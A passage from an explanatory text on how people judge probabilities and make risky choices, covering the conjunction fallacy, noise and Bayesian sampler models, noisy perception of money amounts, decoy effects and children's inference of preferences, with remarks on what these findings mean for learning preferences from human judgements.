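and the last term cannot be negative. This is the conjunction rule, and psychologists call breaking it the conjunction fallacy.

The fallacy is a bigger problem for Bayesian psychology than a false belief about Linda would be. An odd prior could explain a false belief, but no set of probabilities makes "T and F" more likely than T. Tversky and Kahneman add that people who break such a simple rule can hardly be expected to follow Bayes' rule, which depends on it.

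Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller but not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman tried several other versions of the question to rule this out.

| Version of the question | Share who broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 82% |
| The same, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
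| Choose a statement to bet on, for a prize of $10 | 56% |
| Rate each from 1 to 9 (graduate students with several statistics courses) | 36% |

They argued that people answer the easier question of how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group. A separate group of students ranked the statements by resemblance, and their average ranks correlated at 0.98 with those for probability. When the researchers described Linda only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the rule.

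The wording matters too. In another problem, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. Only 25% did so when the question was how many men out of 100 fit each description. People evidently can apply the rule but often don't notice that it is relevant.

The statistician Dennis Lindley had suggested that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out". Tversky and Kahneman disagreed, and thought the evidence counted against any theory in which people have coherent beliefs disturbed by random errors. Two later models are theories of this kind.

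### Counting remembered cases

Exact Bayesian calculation quickly becomes impractical. Just six variables have more than three million possible arrangements of cause and effect. Statisticians therefore often draw random samples from the posterior and count how many have the property of interest. People may do something similar, using memories and imagined cases as samples. Someone wondering whether they can knock down a coconut at a village fair might recall earlier throws, or imagine a few new ones, and count the hits.

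Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, add one source of error to this counting. A person recalls past cases and checks each for the event in question, but misreads a case with probability d. If the true proportion of such cases in memory is P, the average estimate is

(1 − 2d) × P + d

With a misreading rate of d = 0.1, the average estimate is 14% for a true probability of 5%, 86% for 95%, and 50% for 50%. Random misreading produces a systematic error because most samples don't contain a rare event, so there are more chances to count it by mistake than to miss it. Psychologists had long known that people's estimates are less extreme than the true probabilities.

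The model also produces conjunction fallacies. Suppose 5% of remembered women like Linda are bank tellers and 4% are feminist bank tellers. The two estimates come from separate noisy counts, so the second will sometimes come out higher. In the simple version of the model, this can't happen more than half the time. In two experiments on Irish weather, people committed the fallacy in 49% and 46% of their answers about pairs such as "cloudy and cold". The 85% for Linda is well above that limit. Costello and Watts attribute it to peculiarities of the task and point to other experiments, including some with bets, where the rate fell to between 10% and 50%.

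Their best evidence comes from sums in which the errors should cancel. For any two events,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Misreading adds d to each of the four estimates and shrinks the true probabilities by the same factor. Two of the estimates are added and two are subtracted, so the result should still average zero. In the first experiment the average was 0.66 on a 100-point scale, even though the same people kept committing the fallacy. If they had been using unrelated rules of thumb for "and" and "or", it would be a strange coincidence if their errors cancelled.

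In the second experiment the sum averaged −3.9, and another sum that should have been zero averaged 3.8. These deviations are small, but they suggest that the noise differs between kinds of question, and Costello and Watts later allowed for more noise in conjunctions. Other sums should equal d instead of zero, so they used those to estimate each person's noise rate. People with higher rates committed the conjunction fallacy more often, with a correlation of 0.57.

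### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the same pull towards the middle without misreading. Someone who pictures a single throw and sees the coconut fall would, by simple counting, put the chance of success at 100%. That is a silly conclusion to draw from one case. A sensible person would adjust it using a prior about how probabilities are usually distributed. In the model, a person who finds S hits in N samples gives the estimate

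(S + b) / (N + 2b)

where b is a constant that measures the strength of the prior. The effect is the same as adding b imaginary hits and b imaginary misses to the count. With b = 1, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, one hit in one sample gives an estimate of 2/3.

The adjustment matters more when there are fewer samples. Zhu and colleagues assume that people draw fewer for a conjunction, because they have to check two things about each case. Suppose that, with unlimited samples from memory and imagination, someone would give Linda a 5% chance of being a bank teller and a 4% chance of being a feminist bank teller. Suppose also that they draw only ten samples for the first question and four for the second, and that b = 1.

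| Statement | Underlying probability | Samples | Average hits | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | 0.05 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.50 / 12 = 0.125 |
| Feminist bank teller | 0.04 | 4 | 0.16 | 1.16 / 6 = 0.193 |

The conjunction now looks likelier on average. In single judgements, its estimate would be higher about 66% of the time, equal 27% and lower 7%. Usually neither search turns up more than one hit, and finding nothing in four tries is weaker evidence against something than finding nothing in ten. With ten samples for both, the conjunction's average would be 0.117, and the averages would obey the conjunction rule.

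Zhu and colleagues estimated b from how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance" occur in a large collection of British texts and what probabilities people take them to mean. The resulting distribution of probabilities gave b = 0.27. With that value, the two averages above become 0.073 and 0.095, so the estimates are less inflated but their order is still reversed.

In this example, with b = 1 and four samples, even an impossible conjunction gets an estimate of 0.167, which is more than the 0.125 for "bank teller". But people obeyed the conjunction rule when they knew only Linda's age and sex. The model can allow for this if the person draws, say, eight samples for the conjunction. A conjunction with a true probability of 0.04 then gets an average estimate of 0.132, just above "bank teller", and one with a true probability of 0.01 gets 0.108, just below it. The sampler can therefore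 reproduce both results, but only if the number of samples falls in the right range.

Samples can also mislead because some cases come to mind more easily than others. In one minute, Tversky and Kahneman's students listed an average of 6.4 seven-letter words ending in "ing" but only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter, even though every word in the first group also belongs to the second. Other students estimated that four pages of a novel would contain 13.4 words of the first kind and 4.7 of the second. Zhu and colleagues accept this as another source of conjunction fallacies. Unlike in the Linda example, drawing more samples in the same way would not help here.

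### Noise against prior

For simple events and conjunctions, the two models predict the same averages if d = b / (N + 2b). In the example, d is 1/12 for "bank teller" and 1/6 for the conjunction. To tell the models apart, Zhu and colleagues asked people to judge conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day. In the noise model, people recall days in general, count the icy days and the days that are both icy and frosty, misreading some, and divide the second count by the first. In the Bayesian sampler, people recall only icy days, count the frosty ones, and adjust the count as usual.

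The two models make different predictions about another set of sums that should come to zero. For example, the chance of ice overall should equal the chance on frosty days times the share of frosty days, plus the chance on other days times their share, so subtracting one side from the other should give zero. The noise model predicts that the sums from people's estimates will average zero. The Bayesian sampler predicts that they will miss zero in one direction if two closely related events are rare, and in the other if they are common. Fifty-nine people answered questions about "icy" and "frosty" weather and about "normal" and "typical" weather. Seven of the eight sums differed from zero, all in the direction the sampler predicts.

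When the researchers fitted both models to each person's average answers, the sampler fitted best for 68% of people and the noise model for 31%. In a second experiment, with 84 people and less closely related weather events, the split was 62% to 38%. On individual answers, before averaging, the sampler fitted better only if people draw no more than about 17 samples. If they can draw more, the two models fitted equally well in the first experiment, and the noise model fitted most people better in the second. People's habit of rounding to the nearest 5 makes these comparisons harder.

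The experiments therefore favour the sampling model's account of conditional questions more than its account of why estimates avoid the extremes. Zhu and colleagues point out that a noise model in which people recalled only icy days would predict the same averages as their own model. In that case, the noise might have survived evolution because it improves accuracy when people draw few samples.

They also concede that the sampler is not fully rational. It uses Bayes' rule correctly within each question, but its priors are inconsistent across questions. Someone who considers every probability equally likely for "T and F", and also for "T and not F", can't consistently do the same for T, whose probability is the sum of the other two. A prior that respected these relations would be about as easy to compute with. But given the same number of samples for each question, it would produce no fallacies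 on average, so it wouldn't fit the data.

The Linda result is still hard to explain fully. More people commit the fallacy when they choose between the two statements than when they give a number for each, although someone making a choice could easily use the same samples for both. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only a summary of their samples and draw fresh ones for each question, and that they draw fewer when they don't have to give a number. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

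A later version drops the assumption that samples are independent. When people name animals, related ones tend to come in runs, so each thought seems to depend on the one before. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) build in this dependence and extend the model to choices, confidence and response times. They propose that much of the variation in people's answers comes from sampling, not from imprecise senses.

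### Why stop after one sample?

Ten samples give a poor estimate of a probability, and a single sample gives a much worse one. But to make a decision, a person often only needs to know which option is better. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) calculates how much accuracy people lose by taking only a few samples.

Suppose the evidence implies that one of two routes to the airport has a 70% chance of being faster. A driver who could sample endlessly would always take that route and be right 70% of the time. A driver who imagines one journey and goes by the result takes it 70% of the time and the other route 30% of the time, and is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Going by the majority of three imagined journeys raises this to 61%. The first sample therefore improves on a random guess by eight percentage points, while the next two together add only about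 three more.

Whether those three points are worth having depends on the time they take. In the table below, every decision is 70–30, acting on it takes ten seconds, and each sample takes one second.

| Samples per decision | Share right | Decisions per hour | Right decisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 360 | 180 |
| 1 | 58% | 327 | 190 |
| 3 | 61% | 277 | 170 |
| 100 | 70% | 33 | 23 |

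One sample is best here because mistakes carry no penalty. If each mistake cancelled one right decision, five samples would be best. For decisions of mixed difficulty, Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best even with this penalty, unless acting takes at least ten times as long as sampling. Their analysis assumes that samples are fully independent. If each imagined journey resembles the last, the driver needs several to learn as much as one independent sample would tell them.

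The calculation implies that people should sample more when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues checked this against 25 earlier studies in which people repeatedly guessed which of two options would pay. People in such studies often choose each option about as often as it pays. This is called probability matching, and deciding from a single sample would produce it. The more money people stood to gain by always choosing the better option, the closer they came to doing so, with a correlation of 0.61. The studies also differed in other ways, so this result supports the idea but doesn't prove it.

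Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned this kind of reasoning into a general method, which they described in 2020 as resource-rational analysis. A strategy is resource-rational if it has the highest expected utility after a deduction for the time and mental effort it uses. Anderson's rational analysis made only minimal assumptions about mental limits, but resource-rational analysis makes those limits central, so it can treat some biases as sensible ways to save time and effort. For example, *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that people recall dramatic events more readily than routine ones, such as another safe drive home, because this is a rational use of limited time. The approach also gives modellers one more thing to adjust, since they rarely know how much time and effort a sample takes.

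Eberhardt and Danks, in *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences*, argue that probability matching should count against Bayesian models. If the evidence gives three hypotheses probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, and everyone in an experiment has the same beliefs and simply wants to be right, then every rational person should choose the third. Yet researchers often count a Bayesian model as successful when 30% of people choose the first, 30% the second and 40% the third. Eberhardt and Danks say that the group then acts as a rational Bayesian learner but its members do not.

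Sampling could explain this pattern, because each person could be deciding by a single draw from the same posterior. This explanation requires dropping the claim that people choose the best option given all their beliefs. Deciding from one sample saves time, which makes it reasonable for someone facing hundreds of small decisions an hour. Saving time is a less convincing reason in one of Eberhardt and Danks's main examples, in which children hear a story about a deer with itchy spots and answer a single question about the cause. A child in no hurry would gain by thinking a little longer, though sampling once may be a habit carried over from busier occasions.

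A simpler possibility is that the experiment failed to give everyone the same beliefs, so that 40% of people firmly believe the third hypothesis and the rest firmly believe something else. One round of answers can't distinguish this from sampling, but asking the same people again can.

### Asking the same person twice

Vul and colleagues cite experiments in which people guessed the same unfamiliar quantity more than once. The errors in one person's guesses were independent, as they would be if each guess were a separate sample rather than a report of a fixed opinion. So the average of two guesses from one person should be more accurate than either guess alone.

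A person can also use the same sample to answer several questions. In one study that Vul and colleagues describe, people learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified seven new objects. The share of people who put each object in a given category matched a Bayesian average over all possible sorting rules. But each person's seven answers looked as if they came from only one or a few rules. Ten answers given in one sitting may therefore contain less information than ten given on different days.

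For preference learning, this means that a single judgement is a noisy draw from what a person believes or wants, and that the noise can be useful. Suppose an annotator (a person who judges outputs to produce training data) thinks a reply is 70% likely to help the user. If the annotator bases each judgement on one fresh mental sample, about seven in ten judgements will be "yes", so the proportion can be used to estimate roughly how strong the belief is. An annotator who always gives the more likely answer will say "yes" ten times out of ten whether the belief is 51% or 99%.

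The split depends on the number of samples as well as on the belief. An annotator with the same 70% belief who goes by the majority of three samples will say "yes" 78% of the time. In the softmax rule, this would look like a higher β. If people sample more when the stakes are high, β depends partly on the situation, and a developer who assumes the same β for quick and careful judgements will misread one of them.

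Averaging many judgements removes the random part of the error but not the systematic part. Suppose the annotator estimates the chance that a piece of advice will cause harm, using ten samples and b = 1, and their underlying belief is 5%. Most single estimates will be about 8%, about a third will be 17%, and the rest will be higher. The average of 25 independent estimates will typically be within a point or two of 12.5%, and adding more estimates would bring it closer to 12.5% rather than to the underlying 5%.

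A developer who knew the size of the pull towards the middle could undo it. Some of Costello and Watts's sums could be used to measure it without knowing the true probability. If all three questions are equally noisy, the estimates for "A and B" and "A and not B" together exceed the estimate for A by exactly d on average. If conjunctions get fewer samples, the excess is larger than d and the correction goes too far. This kind of correction also can't repair an estimate based on cases that come to mind too easily.

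The pull also varies between people and occasions. An annotator with the same 5% belief who has time for only four samples will estimate 20% on average. A developer could easily mistake the gap between 12.5% and 20% for a difference of opinion.

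## Choosing between a sure sum and a gamble

People can misjudge amounts as well as probabilities, and these errors affect their choices. Economists have studied this effect closely using small sums of money.

Someone who can have either $10 for certain or a 58% chance of $18 will often take the $10, although the gamble pays $10.44 on average. The usual explanation is that each extra dollar adds a little less utility than the one before. This is plausible when the stakes are a house or a year's salary, but a few dollars hardly change anyone's wealth. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if utility curved sharply enough to explain why people refuse small favourable bets, the same people would also have to refuse extremely favourable larger ones. The curve also doesn't explain why someone who refuses a gamble may accept the same one an hour later.

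Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) argue in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* that people choose cautiously and inconsistently between a sure sum and a gamble because their perception of the amounts is noisy.

### A noisy sense of amounts

When people compare two clouds of dots without counting, they can tell 10 from 12 about as well as 50 from 60. Their accuracy depends on the ratio of the numbers, as it would if they placed each number on a logarithmic scale with equal noise everywhere. People seem to use a similar scale for written numbers. For example, when they estimate the prices of products, the spread of their guesses grows in proportion to the price.

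According to Khaw and colleagues, the noise matters when people judge by feel, without doing the arithmetic, whether a chance of one amount is better than another amount for certain. People can still repeat both figures exactly and will always prefer $22 to $20.

Let C be the sure sum, and let the gamble pay X with probability p and nothing otherwise. The person's impression of each amount is its logarithm plus random noise with variance ν². The person also has a prior about the amounts they are likely to see. On the logarithmic scale it is a bell curve with variance σ², and it is the same for X and C. By Bayes' rule, the best estimate of each amount on this scale is a weighted average of the impression and the prior mean. The weight on the impression is

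w = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

so if the noise variance is a third of the prior variance, w is 0.75.

The person wants as much money as possible on average, and therefore takes the gamble if p times the estimate of X is greater than the estimate of C. Write r(X) and r(C) for the two impressions. The prior mean adds the same amount to both estimates and cancels out, which leaves

log p + w × r(X) > w × r(C)

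or, after rearranging,

r(X) − r(C) > log(1/p) / w

The noise averages zero, so the person takes the gamble exactly half the time when

log(X/C) = log(1/p) / w

With p = 0.58 and w = 0.75, the right-hand side is 0.545 / 0.75 = 0.726, so X must be 2.07 times C. A prize of 1.72 times C would make the gamble worth C on average.

Suppose the sure sum is $10 and the prior centres on $15. The prior pulls the $10 up, so that it typically seems like $11.07, and pulls a prize of $20.67 down to $19.08. Since 58% of $19.08 is $11.07, the two options seem equally good, although the gamble is really worth $11.99. (A small correction, which is the same for both amounts, makes no difference to the comparison.)

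This person looks risk-averse but doesn't dislike risk. Because their impressions of the amounts are noisy, the pull towards the prior earns them more money on average. Most pairs of amounts in the prior are fairly close together, so when the prize seems far larger than the sure sum, they are more likely to be overestimating the gap than underestimating it.

Noise makes the person more erratic and more cautious. In the table, p stays at 0.58, σ is 0.35 and only the noise varies.

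| Noise (ν) | Weight on the impression (w) | X/C needed for indifference | Takes a gamble worth C on average | Takes a gamble with X = 3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.72 | Indifferent | 100% |
| 0.12 | 0.9 | 1.83 | 36% | 99.9% |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 2.07 | 26% | 90% |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 2.97 | 14% | 51% |

The usual economic models use separate numbers for how much a person dislikes risk and how randomly they choose, but here the noise affects both.

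The model also predicts that people will take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. A prior that makes a large prize seem smaller also makes a large loss seem smaller, so a gamble that might cost a lot looks better than it is. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found this pattern in 1979. Suppose one person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. A second person receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both are choosing between $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but in problems of this form most people took the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second. With w = 0.75 and the noise from the table, the model predicts that 21% will gamble in the first version and 79% in the second.

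### Testing the model on students

Khaw and colleagues recruited 20 students at Columbia University and gave each several hundred choices between a sure sum and a gamble. Every gamble had a 0.58 probability of paying off. The sure sum took one of six values between $5.55 and $31.40, and the gamble's prize was between one and four times as large. The researchers avoided round numbers to discourage mental arithmetic. They repeated each choice several times in random order so that they could measure how often a student took each gamble instead of assuming one fixed preference.

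If the model is right, only the ratio of the prize to the sure sum should matter. A student should choose a gamble for $11.10 over a sure $5.55 as often as a gamble for $44.40 over a sure $22.20. The students' curves for the different sure sums nearly coincided, except that the curve for the largest sum was flatter. The researchers suggest that students did not expect prizes above about $50 and so underestimated them.

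They also compared the noisy-perception model with models that add random variation to a curved utility. When they fitted each student separately, the next-best model was the softmax rule applied to a curved utility. Both models had two adjustable numbers per student. On choices held back from the fitting, the noisy-perception model made the students' choices about 36,000 times as probable overall as the softmax model did.

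The students who chose more erratically were also more cautious, as the model predicts. A 2018 replication led by Garcia found the same link, and also that people who were worse at comparing clouds of dots were more erratic and more cautious with gambles. That result is harder to explain if caution is purely a taste, since a dislike of risk would not obviously make anyone worse at comparing dots.

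The main experiment had few participants, low stakes and only one probability. Holt and Laury had earlier found that people became more cautious when real prizes rose to hundreds of dollars. The model does not predict this from noise alone, and Khaw and colleagues accept that diminishing utility may matter for sums that large.

### Changing the range of amounts

If caution and inconsistency come from noise, researchers should be able to alter them by changing the amounts people expect. In *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*, Frydman and Jin (2020) tested a version of the model in which the noise adapts. They borrowed from neuroscience the idea that the brain has limited capacity for telling amounts apart and devotes most of it to the amounts it encounters most often. Someone who has recently seen only prizes between $16 and $24 should tell $20 from $21 more easily than someone who has seen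 prizes from $8 to $32.

Researchers gave 150 students 300 choices between a sure sum and a gamble from a narrow range of amounts and 300 from a wide one, in random order. The gamble always had a 50% chance of paying off. Thirty pairs of amounts appeared in both conditions, so the researchers could compare identical choices.

| | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | $16 to $24 | $8 to $32 |
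| Sure sum | $8 to $12 | $4 to $16 |
| Rise in the chance of taking the sure sum when it grows by $1 | 18.6 points | 13.7 points |
| Average time to decide | 1.97 seconds | 2.20 seconds |

The students then did a task without gambles, judging whether a two-digit number was above or below 65. For numbers between 56 and 74, they were right 95.0% of the time if they had been seeing only numbers in that range, and 92.3% if they had been seeing numbers from 31 to 99. This supports the idea that the range affects how precisely people judge the numbers themselves.

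Hertel, Igan and Smith (2023), in *On the dynamics of the responses in Frydman and Jin (2022)*, reanalysed the gambling data and reached a different conclusion. If students were learning the range, their sensitivity to common amounts should have grown as the experiment went on, but it did not. The reanalysis suggests that students were less sensitive to amounts that differed a lot from the one they had just seen. Amounts jump further between trials when the range is wide, so this alone could produce the difference between the two conditions. Once Hertel and colleagues took the previous trial into account, the effect of the range itself was mostly too weak to detect.

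Hertel and colleagues also examined a second experiment, in which 200 online participants saw mostly high amounts for half the session and mostly low amounts for the other half. The published analysis had found that people gambled more when high amounts were common, as the theory predicts. But Hertel and colleagues found no reliable increase in the first half of the session, before anyone had switched conditions.

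The reanalysis is a serious problem for the claim that people learn a whole distribution of payoffs and adapt to it optimally, but less of a problem for the claim that recent amounts affect how people judge the next one. Someone who relies on the last amount they saw has a very crude prior, like a student who predicts a life span from one or two remembered relatives. Either way, the order of the questions can affect the answers, which makes it harder to infer preferences from them.

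### The decoy effect

A choice between two options can also depend on what else is available. Suppose gamble A has an 80% chance of paying $10, gamble B has a 40% chance of paying $20, and people split evenly between them. Then a third gamble, D, is added, with a 70% chance of paying $10. Nobody should want D, because A is more likely to pay the same amount. Yet adding an option like D often makes people choose A over B. Psychologists call this the decoy effect, or the attraction effect.

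The softmax rule does not allow this shift, because under that rule the ratio between the probabilities of choosing A and B depends only on their own utilities. If 6% of people choose D, the rule predicts that A and B will get 47% each. A developer who assumed softmax and saw A get 60% would conclude that people value A more than B, although the same people had no preference between them before D appeared.

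Many researchers have taken the decoy effect as evidence that people do not maximize value. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, argue that it can be a sensible response to noise. In their model, people have a noisy estimate of what each option is worth but can also see how the options rank on each feature. It is hard to multiply 80% by $10 and 40% by $20 at a glance, but easy to see that A is better than D.

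Suppose, as an extreme case, that a person has no idea what any of the three options is worth, and each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The expected value of each option is then 5. Once the person sees that A is better than D, the expected value of A rises to 6.7, the average of the larger of two random draws. B pays more than D but is less likely to pay, so the comparison does not show which is better, and B's expected value stays at 5. The person should now choose A. The decoy would matter less if the person had better estimates of the values, and it wouldn't matter at all if the estimates were perfect.

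Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of expected value on attraction effect preference reversals*, point out that earlier demonstrations of the attraction effect used options of roughly equal value, so people lost little when a decoy swayed them. Hao and Lewis (2024) found that differences in how people rank the features of options partly explain why decoys change some choices and not others. This fits an account based on rankings, though much of the variation remains unexplained.

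The account also depends on the decoy being informative. If a seller adds D to steer customers towards A, the customers' inference may still be reasonable given what they know. But a developer who knows why D is there should not count the extra choices of A as evidence that people prefer it.

### Gambles without the risk

If people misjudge gambles because amounts and odds are hard to combine, they should make similar errors when there is no risk. Oprea (2024) tested this in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* with what he called mirrors. A lottery might offer a 10% chance of $25. Its mirror pays 10% of $25, or $2.50, for certain, but the experimenter describes it in pieces so that it resembles the lottery.

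Oprea tested for the patterns behind prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's influential description of risky choice. People tend to overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones, and to do the reverse for losses. They also tend to give losses more weight than equal gains. Oprea found these patterns in the mirrors too, often as strongly as in the lotteries. The people who showed them most in one task also tended to show them in the other. He concluded that much of this behaviour comes from difficulty in valuing complicated things rather than from feelings about risk.

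Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, argue that many participants misunderstood the task. Three quarters made mistakes on the comprehension questions, and these participants often gave answers that made no sense, such as valuing a plainly better option below a worse one. The remaining quarter mostly valued the mirrors correctly but still valued the lotteries as prospect theory describes.

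Confused people can appear to follow prospect theory, because random answers average near the middle of the scale. If someone values a gamble by picking a sum between $0 and $25 at random, their answers will average $12.50. That is above the expected value of a 10% chance of $25 ($2.50) and below that of a 90% chance ($22.50), which is the pattern prospect theory predicts for gains.

Oprea replied in March 2025 that the pattern still appears in the average valuations of the participants who made no mistakes, and that the median is a poor summary of their answers. In *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, a shorter response to a blog post by one of the critics, he added that he had not rejected prospect theory as a description of what people do, but was asking what it describes.

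The critics have good reason to doubt that the experiment shows lotteries and mirrors to be equivalent, but their result is still compatible with the noisy-perception model. Anyone can find the correct value of a mirror by multiplying, but a lottery has no correct value, so a careful participant might calculate the first and still judge the second by feel. To find out whether the remaining caution reflects a preference, we would need to know how these participants choose after someone has done the arithmetic for them.

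### Constructed preferences

In the explanations so far, people want something definite, such as more money, but judge imperfectly how to get it. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic proposed that people often have no settled preference until someone asks, and then construct one to suit the question.

Their main evidence came from asking about the same gambles in two ways. Suppose one bet has a 90% chance of paying $10 and another has a 30% chance of paying $30, so both are worth $9 on average. When people choose between such bets, they tend to take the one more likely to pay, but when asked how much they would pay for each, they tend to offer more for the one with the bigger prize. Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012) found the same reversal in a study that also tracked eye movements. They built on earlier evidence that where people look both reflects and influences what they prefer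 at that moment. Perhaps people pay more attention to the odds when choosing and to the money when naming a price.

A person who acted on all these answers could lose money. They might pay $11 for the bet with the bigger prize, swap it for the safer bet, which they prefer, and then sell that one for $8.

Random noise alone would not explain this well. If people used the same noisy estimates for choosing and pricing, they would contradict themselves about equally often in each direction. A Bayesian could add that the two questions bring different information to mind, or that people find one kind of estimate harder than the other. It would then be difficult to distinguish the two views by observing behaviour, although they differ on whether people had a preference before they were asked.

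If people have a stable preference and report it noisily, a developer who asks in several ways and models the noise correctly should get closer to it with more data. But if people construct the preference when asked, each way of asking may lead to a different stable answer, and a larger sample will only measure those answers more precisely.

### Which part of a choice to honour

The chooser with w = 0.75 typically behaves like someone who perceives amounts perfectly but values x dollars at x^0.75. Both are indifferent when the prize is 2.07 times the sure sum. An analyst who assumed perfect perception could therefore fit that curve to the first chooser's decisions and conclude that this person values each extra dollar less than the one before. The curve might predict similar choices quite well, but it would contain the person's perception error.

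Suppose a system then makes 100 separate choices on this person's behalf between $10 and a 58% chance of $20. If it follows the fitted utility, it will always take the sure sum and collect $1,000. If it treats the person's caution as an error, it will always gamble and collect $1,160 on average, with about a 4% chance of ending up with less than $1,000. Always gambling is better for someone who wanted the most money and misjudged the amounts, but worse for someone who needs $10 tonight for the train home.

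The system cannot determine from choices alone which of these people it is serving, so it needs other evidence. If noise causes the caution, distraction should increase it, while time and a calculator should reduce it. Khaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people became more cautious when they had a second mental task. Someone who still prefers the $10 after seeing that the gamble is worth $11.60 is more likely to be expressing a real preference.

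Some economists also ask people how certain they are that they made the right choice, and treat doubt as a sign of a possible mistake. In 2026, Bernheim and colleagues tested whether such doubt reliably identifies choices that people could improve. *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, written in response, includes a comprehension question that separates doubt about the decision from doubt about whether the lottery will pay, since a person can be quite sure that they want to gamble without knowing whether they will win.

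If a person formed a preference only when asked, there would be no earlier preference for any of these checks to recover. The developer would then have to choose between ways of asking, for example by showing people that their choices and prices conflict and asking which they want the system to act on.

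## How children and adults infer preferences from choices

People work out each other's preferences every day, mostly by watching what others choose. Children can do it before they start school. Their conclusions are close to those of a statistical model that economists use to predict which cars and refrigerators people will buy.

The model is called the mixed multinomial logit, and Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, propose that children use something like it in reverse. It treats each option as a bundle of features, such as "red" and "round", and gives the chooser a weight for each feature. The utility of an option is the sum of the weights of its features:

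u(option) = sum of w(f) over every feature f that the option has

The chooser then picks by the softmax rule with β = 1. The model is called "mixed" because the weights differ from person to person. The learner's prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero, so liking and disliking start out equally probable.

The learner can use features to generalise to new objects. Someone who picks a red ball, a red cup and a red hat will probably like a red kite. But a child who notices only some features can infer the wrong preference. If all the red toys are also round, and the child pays attention only to shape, the child will conclude that the person likes round things.

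### What the squirrel left in the box

Tamar Kushnir, Fei Xu and Henry Wellman (2010) showed 3- and 4-year-olds a squirrel puppet and a box of toys. The puppet looked into the box and took out five red discs. The box held only red discs for some children, equal numbers of red discs and blue plastic flowers for others, and 18% discs and 82% flowers for the rest. The experimenter then put out a disc, a flower and a new toy, a yellow cylinder, and asked the child to pick the one Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys the second time.

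The puppet took five discs each time, so only the toys he left behind could change what the children concluded. If he had picked at random, the probability of taking five discs would have been 1 for the first box, about 0.03 (0.5^5) for the second, and about 0.0002 (0.18^5) for the third.

To turn this into a judgement about preference, suppose a flower is worth 0 to Squirrel and a disc is worth 0, 1 or 3, and the child considers these three values equally likely. The table assumes that the mix of toys in the box stays the same as Squirrel takes discs out.

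| Share of discs in the box | Probability of five discs if a disc is worth 0 | If it is worth 1 | If it is worth 3 | Posterior probability that it is worth 3 | Times children picked the disc, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 77% | 1.29 |
| 18% | 0.0002 | 0.007 | 0.36 | 98% | 1.67 |

As discs become rarer, Squirrel is less likely to draw five in a row whether or not he prefers them, but the probability falls much faster if he has no preference. The children learned from a sign that the draws were not random, whereas players in the number game learned from examples because they knew the program drew them at random.

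The full model allows for any strength of liking or disliking, and its predictions were close to the children's averages. Changing its one adjustable number hardly affected the fit, but there were only three averages to match.

The model fitted least well when the box held only discs. Squirrel had no other toy to take, so the model treats his choices as uninformative. If the children had guessed among the three toys, they would have picked the disc an average of 0.67 times out of 2, but they picked it 0.96 times. The difference could be due to chance, but Lucas and colleagues suggest that the children also considered what else Squirrel might have done, such as leaving the box alone. Taking five discs would then be weak evidence that he liked them. The fit improved when the researchers added an unseen alternative to each of his choices. The researchers predict that children would stop favouring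 the disc if the puppet clearly had to take something.

### How much does the puppet like it?

Jane Hu and colleagues tested whether children also notice how strong a preference is. A puppet chose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The 31 children, who were about 4 years old, never saw it choose between A and B. 86% of the children said the puppet preferred A, even though it had chosen B more times.

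The softmax rule leads to the same conclusion. A chooser who values B 0.85 units more than C will take B 70% of the time. Seven choices of B out of ten are about 29 times as probable with a gap of 0.85 as with a gap of 3. Five out of five are 4.7 times as probable with the larger gap as with the smaller one. The extra choices of B make it more certain that the puppet likes B, but the three times it took C show that it doesn't like B very much.

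One puppet made all the choices, so the children could attribute the difference in consistency to the toys if they assumed the puppet was equally careful throughout.

The children also compared each toy with a new one, D. They expected the puppet to prefer A to D 82% of the time, B to D 57% and C to D 36%. This is roughly what the model's prior implies, since a toy with unknown features has an expected utility of zero.

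Christine Fawcett and Lori Markson found that 2-year-olds can use people's preferences to guess about objects they can't see. Two actors showed opposite tastes in toys, and one always liked the toy that children found more interesting. Each actor then looked at a hidden toy and called it a favourite, and the child chose one of the hidden toys. Children relied on a shared taste in toys more when the hidden objects were new toys than when they were food. The model makes the same distinction because it includes some features that belong to one category and others that belong to several. The children's choices were more extreme than the model predicted. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the children may have expected everyone to like the more interesting toys, which the model's neutral prior does not allow for.

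### Broccoli and crackers

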